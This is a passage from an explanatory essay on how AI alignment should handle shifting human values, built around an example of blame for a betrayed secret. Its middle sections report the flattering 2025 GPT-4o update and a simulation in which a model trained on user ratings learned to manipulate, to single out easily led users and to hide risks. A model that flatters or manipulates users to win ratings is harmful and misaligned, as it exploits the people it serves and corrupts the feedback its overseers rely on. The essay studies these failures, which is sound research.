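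Carroll and colleagues also compare current training methods with these notions, though the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Video recommenders that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard training on paid raters' comparisons is more like final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. But this training directly rewards the chatbot for winning over the rater, for example through flattery or a confident tone, and not for changing later users. The incentive to change users is more direct when users supply the ratings.

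### Whether deployed systems exploit this

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse. The small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

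OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged such flattery at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from those principles and teaches the model to apply them using signals such as users' ratings. So the model's behavior changed without a change in the principles. But the episode doesn't show that people's judgments had changed, because the company had changed how much their existing tastes counted in training. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to make users fonder of flattery.

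Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, searched Claude conversations for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training directly on those ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for making users' moral decisions for them.

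The researchers then tested whether a standard preference model (also called a reward model) would do the same. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behavior from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make the behavior much more or less common. The program that classified the replies was unreliable in places, so the true effect may be even smaller than measured. This preference model did not seem to favor such replies as users apparently did, but it did not correct for the users' preference either.

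Potentially harmful conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could produce that trend, but so could new models, users becoming more comfortable sharing their troubles, or a change in who left ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

The clearest evidence that training can produce manipulation comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for approving of things like drug use or theft. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage such behavior. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it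 learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

The model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The researchers decided in advance which users were easily led, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model had no chance to reshape anyone's values over months. One setting, in which users hesitated over a harmful act such as trying cigarettes, came closer to the three-period example. Users who went ahead had a good experience and were more likely to rate the chatbot highly. The model learned to leave out the risks and nudge users toward the act. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because they had arranged for the harmful choice to turn out well.

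To find the same thing in a deployed chatbot, researchers would have to show that training on users' ratings makes the chatbot more likely to change how users judge blame, and that this change raises its later ratings. They could randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on users' ratings or to one trained without them. Months later, they would ask both groups about quarrels that neither chatbot had discussed. If the first group had become more lenient than the second and now preferred replies that excused people, whatever the source, the chatbot would have changed the judgment of the people who rate it.

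After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But if a chatbot can gradually change its users so that they no longer regret the flattery, their long-term satisfaction will also be high.

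## Which values should guide AI when values change

Developers can correct raters' false beliefs about minds and translate concepts whose meaning has changed, but they must still decide whether AI should follow a change in values. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules for such cases, including freezing earlier values and weighing a person's past self against their future self. Each rule requires a moral judgment that developers can't get from ratings.

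### Separating belief, concept and value

Suppose 40% of raters in 2024 preferred the reply that excuses the man who told his friend's secret, and 65% prefer it in 2030. Part of the rise may come from a false belief, such as that people under strain can't control what they say. To find out how much, the company could give a random group of the 2030 raters accurate information about strain and self-control. Suppose 59% of this group then prefer the excusing reply.

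Another part may come from a changed concept. If the company's guidelines favor replies that encourage people to "take responsibility", some raters may now think this only means admitting to having caused something. The company could explain that in 2024 the phrase meant the man should accept that he could have kept quiet and that he owes his friend an apology. Suppose support among informed raters then falls to 54%.

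Correcting the belief removed 6 points of the 25-point rise, and translating the concept removed another 5. The remaining 14 points reflect a change in what raters care about and are enough to turn a minority into a majority.

Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard them as only a partial solution. They work as a guide when people's preferences change because they have learned something. But preferences can also drift, or change because people have a transformative experience or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Some people change their preferences on purpose, such as by taking up an art form to appreciate it better. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information gives no reason to favor either.

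Translation has a similar limit. Developers can use it to learn what the 2024 guideline required, but not whether the older concept of responsibility was better than the newer one.

### Whether responsibility itself can change

On a realist view, whether the man is responsible depends on facts about him, such as whether he understood what he was doing and could have acted on a reason to keep quiet. Other people's resentment is at most evidence of those facts. If raters become more lenient while the facts stay the same, one generation is closer to the truth than the other, and an AI that follows opinion may adopt its mistakes.

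Realists can still accept that some verdicts change with social practice. If people stopped treating "keep this to yourself" as binding, a man who repeated what he heard would no longer be breaking a promise. The verdict on him would change because he had done something different, even though the standard for judging him stayed the same.

The main alternative goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, which begins with how much people care about one another's intentions. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will normally resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, because they respond to the goodwill or ill will people show. Many philosophers take him to mean that to be responsible is to be a suitable target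 for such attitudes. On this *response-dependent* view, a deep enough change in the attitudes could change who is responsible.

In *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2017) defends a version of this view, though he says that most philosophers reject it and that Strawson more or less asserts it without argument. He compares blame with humor. On one theory, a joke is funny if people typically laugh at it. On the matching theory of blame, the man would stop being blameworthy once people typically stopped getting angry about betrayed secrets. If this theory were right, a company could make its chatbot's lenient advice correct by making enough users lenient.

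Shoemaker rejects this theory of humor because it makes sense to say that a popular comedian just isn't funny. He thinks a joke is funny if it merits amusement, and that human sensibilities determine which kinds of things merit it. Similarly, a person can merit anger even if nobody is angry. So the facts about blame would not change just because fewer raters were angry, although they might if the underlying human sensibility changed. A philosopher could rule out even that possibility by tying blame to the sensibility people have today, but people in 2030 could just as reasonably tie it to theirs. Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, note that Shoemaker deals only with blameworthiness and anger, so his argument may not extend to gratitude or praise.

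The main objection to response-dependence is that a whole society can be wrong about responsibility. Shoemaker quotes Fischer and Ravizza, who imagine a world where nobody holds women or minorities responsible for what they do, and another where people hold those with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. Both practices seem mistaken, however settled they are. Shoemaker can reply that the people in these worlds fail to see who merits anger. But facts about the people they misjudge, such as what those people can understand, seem to explain this failure, and that explanation sounds realist.

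Realists have trouble saying what all blameworthy acts have in common without mentioning anger. Shoemaker illustrates this by criticizing the theory that funny things are incongruous. A Salvador Dalí painting is incongruous but may only baffle people, while a piano crashing down a flight of stairs can be funny without being incongruous. Realists may answer that blame is less varied than humor, and that an account based on responding to reasons covers most of it. In practice, though, developers can still look for the facts about responsibility only through human judgments, including those that AI may have influenced.

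The two views differ less for developers than they seem to, because ratings can be wrong on either one, about who is responsible if realism is true and about who merits anger if Shoemaker is right. Ratings are authoritative only on the theory that blame is whatever people typically feel. Few philosophers would want to defend that theory, since it would let a company create the moral facts it is graded on by changing what people feel.

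### When leniency is progress

Skeptics about moral responsibility would welcome a decline in retribution, even though any move away from present values can look like a loss when judged by those values. They start from a premise found in *Luck Swallows Everything*, that people are not ultimately responsible for the factors that determine what kind of person they are. Pereboom and other skeptics conclude that nobody deserves to suffer for what they do. A society could still confine dangerous people to protect others, and ask people who wrong their friends to apologize in order to repair the friendship.

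Strawson describes what such a society might lose. He contrasts the reactive attitudes with the *objective attitude*, which means seeing a person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. You can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't really quarrel or reason with them. People take this attitude toward small children and the severely mentally ill, and sometimes, briefly, toward ordinary adults to escape the strain of dealing with them.

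Strawson finds it "practically inconceivable" that accepting a theory such as determinism could make people take the objective attitude toward everyone all the time. He adds that if people could choose whether to do so, they should weigh the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. This directly challenges the skeptics, who think the choice should depend on the truth about where character comes from.

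Strawson's confidence may not carry over to AI, because he was considering a belief that people adopt for theoretical reasons, whereas a chatbot that helps someone avoid difficult conversations would work through habit. The chatbot would make the refuge he describes available at any hour, and people might use it for longer than they could keep up the objective attitude unaided.

The excusing reply in the opening example contains two pleas that Strawson would treat differently. Saying that the man meant no harm presents him as a responsible person who showed no ill will on this occasion. Saying that he was under strain gives his friend a reason to suspend her usual attitude toward him for a while, as if he were not himself. Forgiveness differs from both because the friend must first hold him responsible. He disowns the attitude he showed her, and she accepts this and gives up her resentment.

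A society could therefore become less retributive because people forgive more, which preserves their respect for one another, or because they increasingly see one another as things to manage. Measuring average blame cannot distinguish these changes, but comparing how people judge different intentions might. Suppose people rate the man's blame from 1 to 7 in two versions of the story.

| | He told the secret to hurt her | He let it slip by accident | Average |
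|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2030, if people are milder but still care about intention | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2030, if people care less about intention | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The average falls by the same amount in both versions of 2030. In the first, people distinguish malice from accident as sharply as before. In the second, they distinguish the two much less, and so lose much of what Strawson thinks people care about in one another. Skeptics might not regret the lost anger, but even they would have reason to worry about this change, because someone who tries to hurt a friend may well do it again.

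### Testing how a change came about

Three tests can help to show whether a change in values deserves to influence AI.

One way to judge a shift toward leniency is to ask whether it would have happened even if leniency were a mistake. A chatbot trained on users' ratings may excuse people because they enjoy being excused, whether or not they have an excuse, so leniency learned from it has no connection to what anyone deserves. Someone who becomes more lenient after studying the argument about luck, or after talking with former prisoners, has reasons that others can examine. A view that spreads through flattery may still be right, but its spread is not evidence for it.

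People can also learn what caused their views to change and say whether they still endorse the change. A man might trust his new leniency less after hearing that his chatbot excused nearly everyone. But someone who has changed thoroughly may be grateful for what changed him. In the example with three periods of chatbot use, the man eventually gave 10 out of 10 to the chatbot that excused people. Researchers should therefore ask people at several stages, and include some who stopped using the chatbot months ago.

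The remaining test is whether people keep the new view after seeing evidence against it. Lenient raters could hear from the friend and learn that she lost a job because of the leak. In Cheng and colleagues' study of chatbots, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person, so some leniency may come from hearing only one side. If the leniency disappears once people have heard from the friend, it was a poor guide to their values. If it remains, they may have considered her interests and still prefer mercy, or they may have stopped listening. Varying the man's intention, as in the table, would help tell these two explanations apart.

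The older, sterner view is not a neutral baseline just because people held it before they used AI, so researchers should apply the same tests to it. People's judgments in 2024 also had causes, including upbringing, religion and crime dramas, and many people held them without hearing the other side.

Passing all three tests would show that a change is informed and that people accept it as their own. Realists would add that people could still be wrong. On a response-dependent view, there may be little more to establish.

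### Earlier, current and idealized values

The simplest proposal is to freeze earlier values. If a company kept using its 2024 ratings, its AI would still hold the man responsible, because 60% of raters preferred that reply then. Freezing values prevents AI from changing the standard by which developers judge it, but it would also preserve past errors. An AI aligned to public opinion from a century ago, for example, might blame people for being depressed.

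An AI that follows current values would excuse the man, because 54% of raters prefer that reply even after the company has corrected their beliefs and translated the guideline. This approach leaves people free to change their minds. But when the people an AI influences also rate it, the approach rewards the AI for changing their minds, as the comparison of eight notions of alignment showed.

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes then agreed. For the man with the secret, the test is whether the raters of 2024 and 2030 would reach the same verdict after learning the facts and reflecting for long enough. If they would, AI could follow that verdict, even if neither group holds it now.

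Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such abstract ideals into practice. The idealization may also depend on the values in dispute. Raters in 2024 might have wished to be more honest with themselves about their failings, while raters in 2030 might wish to be gentler. If each group became more like the people they wished to be, their verdicts could move further apart. If they reflected with a chatbot's help, its tendencies could also influence the verdicts that were supposed to correct it.

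### Weighing past and future selves

Tomašev and colleagues summarize a 2019 book by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which argues that a person whose values will change should base decisions on a weighted combination of what their past, present and expected future selves value. They point out that an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to the past selves.

The totals that the original man and the changed man gave each option in the example with three periods show how this might work. If the original man's view has weight p and the changed man's has weight 1 − p, the scores are:

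Hold him responsible: 18p + 3(1 − p)

Excuse him: 6p + 30(1 − p)

Stay out of it: 15

The chatbot should hold him responsible if p is above 0.8, excuse him if p is below 0.625, and take no position if p is in between. With equal weights, it should excuse him, by 18 points to 15.

Excusing the man wins with equal weights partly because the changed man gives his favorite reply 10, the top of the scale, while the original man gives his favorite only 6. If the changed man has just become a more generous rater, the sum overstates how much he benefits. Counting his scores also risks letting the chatbot create its own supporters, because he will exist only if it excuses the original man.

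Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the problem of choosing the weights. They add that dividing a person into a series of selves leaves out the unity of a life. The friend who wants an apology, for instance, expects it from the same man who told her secret, however much he has changed since.

### The 2026 proposals

Tomašev and colleagues recommend *adaptive alignment*. When a user's values no longer fit society's current conditions, the assistant should pull the user less strongly toward its outdated picture of them until they catch up. Their simulations suggest that the assistant also has to update that picture faster during the change, or it will pull the user back toward the old values when the full pull returns.

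This works in the simulation because the program contains a correct answer, the set of values that best fits current conditions. Real developers have no such answer and would need a substitute. If they used prevailing opinion, the assistant would treat a user who still believes in apologizing as behind the times and let him drift toward leniency. That could help or harm him, depending on whether leniency is progress. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful from harmful change.

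Kanwal and Tran start from the position that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not set the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and deeper values against one another.
- The person should still endorse the overall course of events when looking back on it.
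- It may change the person's preferences only by a limited amount, and only at a limited speed.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

A chatbot that followed these limits could not encourage the man to believe that strain had left him no control if the evidence suggested otherwise. If he was unsure whether to end the friendship, it would favor steps he could undo, such as waiting a week before blocking his friend's number. A limit of one point per period would also rule out the chatbot that raised his rating of being excused from 2 in the first period to 10 in the second.

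The limits give less guidance on the 14 points that reflect changed values. The rule about factual beliefs explicitly excludes moral disagreement. The rule about looking back relies on the person's judgment at the end, so a chatbot that had made the man fond of excuses would pass. The main safeguard is therefore the limit on the chatbot's influence, which depends on the baseline chosen. The chatbot may have changed him a lot compared with talking to nobody, but very little compared with talking to an indulgent brother.

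Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave open the choice of baseline and the size of each limit. They say that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They also accept that limiting influence can be wrong when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with the norms of a good assistant, which avoids choosing between the man's earlier and later values. They describe a good assistant as one that helps a person make hard choices for themselves without pretending to know the best answer. It also lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and respects the values of others. Such an assistant might tell the man what his friend may have lost, say that strain makes his lapse easier to understand, and leave the judgment to him.

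The people affected by these norms are supposed to negotiate them, so the friend whose secret was betrayed would have a say. That is an advantage over adding up what the man's own selves want, which leaves the friend out. But people negotiating in 2030 would rely on the values they hold then, and might agree that a good assistant never makes anyone feel guilty.

### When AI systems learn from people they have taught

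All these proposals assume that developers can find out what people would value without AI's influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if they can't. In the blame case, a company might train a chatbot on lenient ratings, and the chatbot might then make its users more lenient. If the company treats those users' new ratings as independent evidence, it counts some of the same opinions twice.

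Qiu and colleagues model a group of people and one AI who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns only from what the people believe. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI is partly repeating their own views. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

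A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as exactly as reliable as its holder claims, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 people, lock-in requires the two levels of trust to be only slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as the group grows, so a billion users would not automatically produce lock-in.

Each time an old opinion travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is also multiplied by the product on the left. If the product is 1.1, the opinion has 6.7 times its original weight after 20 round trips, so early errors overwhelm new measurements. If the product is 0.9, only 12% of the original weight remains, and new evidence can correct the group. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer. When values change, it shows how a view could become entrenched, but not that the view is wrong.

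Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, which debated four topics taken from Reddit. In each round, the copies consulted an authority that they believed was an expert but that only summarized their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies had instructions to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence, so people might behave differently.

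The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about a year of conversations on a free ChatGPT site with 167,062 users, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in their messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

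They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not their views on those concepts. Two users could score as very similar even if one argues for forgiving a friend and the other argues against it. Users might also mention fewer concepts only because they have learned what a chatbot is good for.

Lock-in need not involve false beliefs or a single shared AI. Personal assistants that hold people to their earlier values could also slow down institutions, an effect that Tomašev and colleagues call *double stagnation*. In their model, outside events push social norms to change at speed v, and institutions also respond to what people value, at rate k. With w for how quickly people learn from society, α for the assistants' influence and λ for how quickly the assistants update, norms actually change at:

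v / [1 + (k / w) × (1 + α / λ)]

If k equals w and there are no assistants, norms change at half of v. Adding assistants, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, halves that pace to a quarter of v. As before, whether this slowdown is harmful depends on whether the change would have been an improvement.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in arises because the AI and the people treat each other as independent sources. A company could reduce the problem by giving less weight to ratings that its own chatbot has influenced, but it would first have to measure that influence, for example by keeping a separate panel of raters who rarely use AI. If the panel's support for the excusing reply also rose from 40% to 54% once the company had corrected beliefs and translated the guideline, something other than the panel's own use of AI would probably be responsible. If support stayed at 40%, the company would have reason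 to suspect its product. The comparison would be imperfect because people who rarely use AI differ from those who use it often, and they still pick up opinions from friends who use it.
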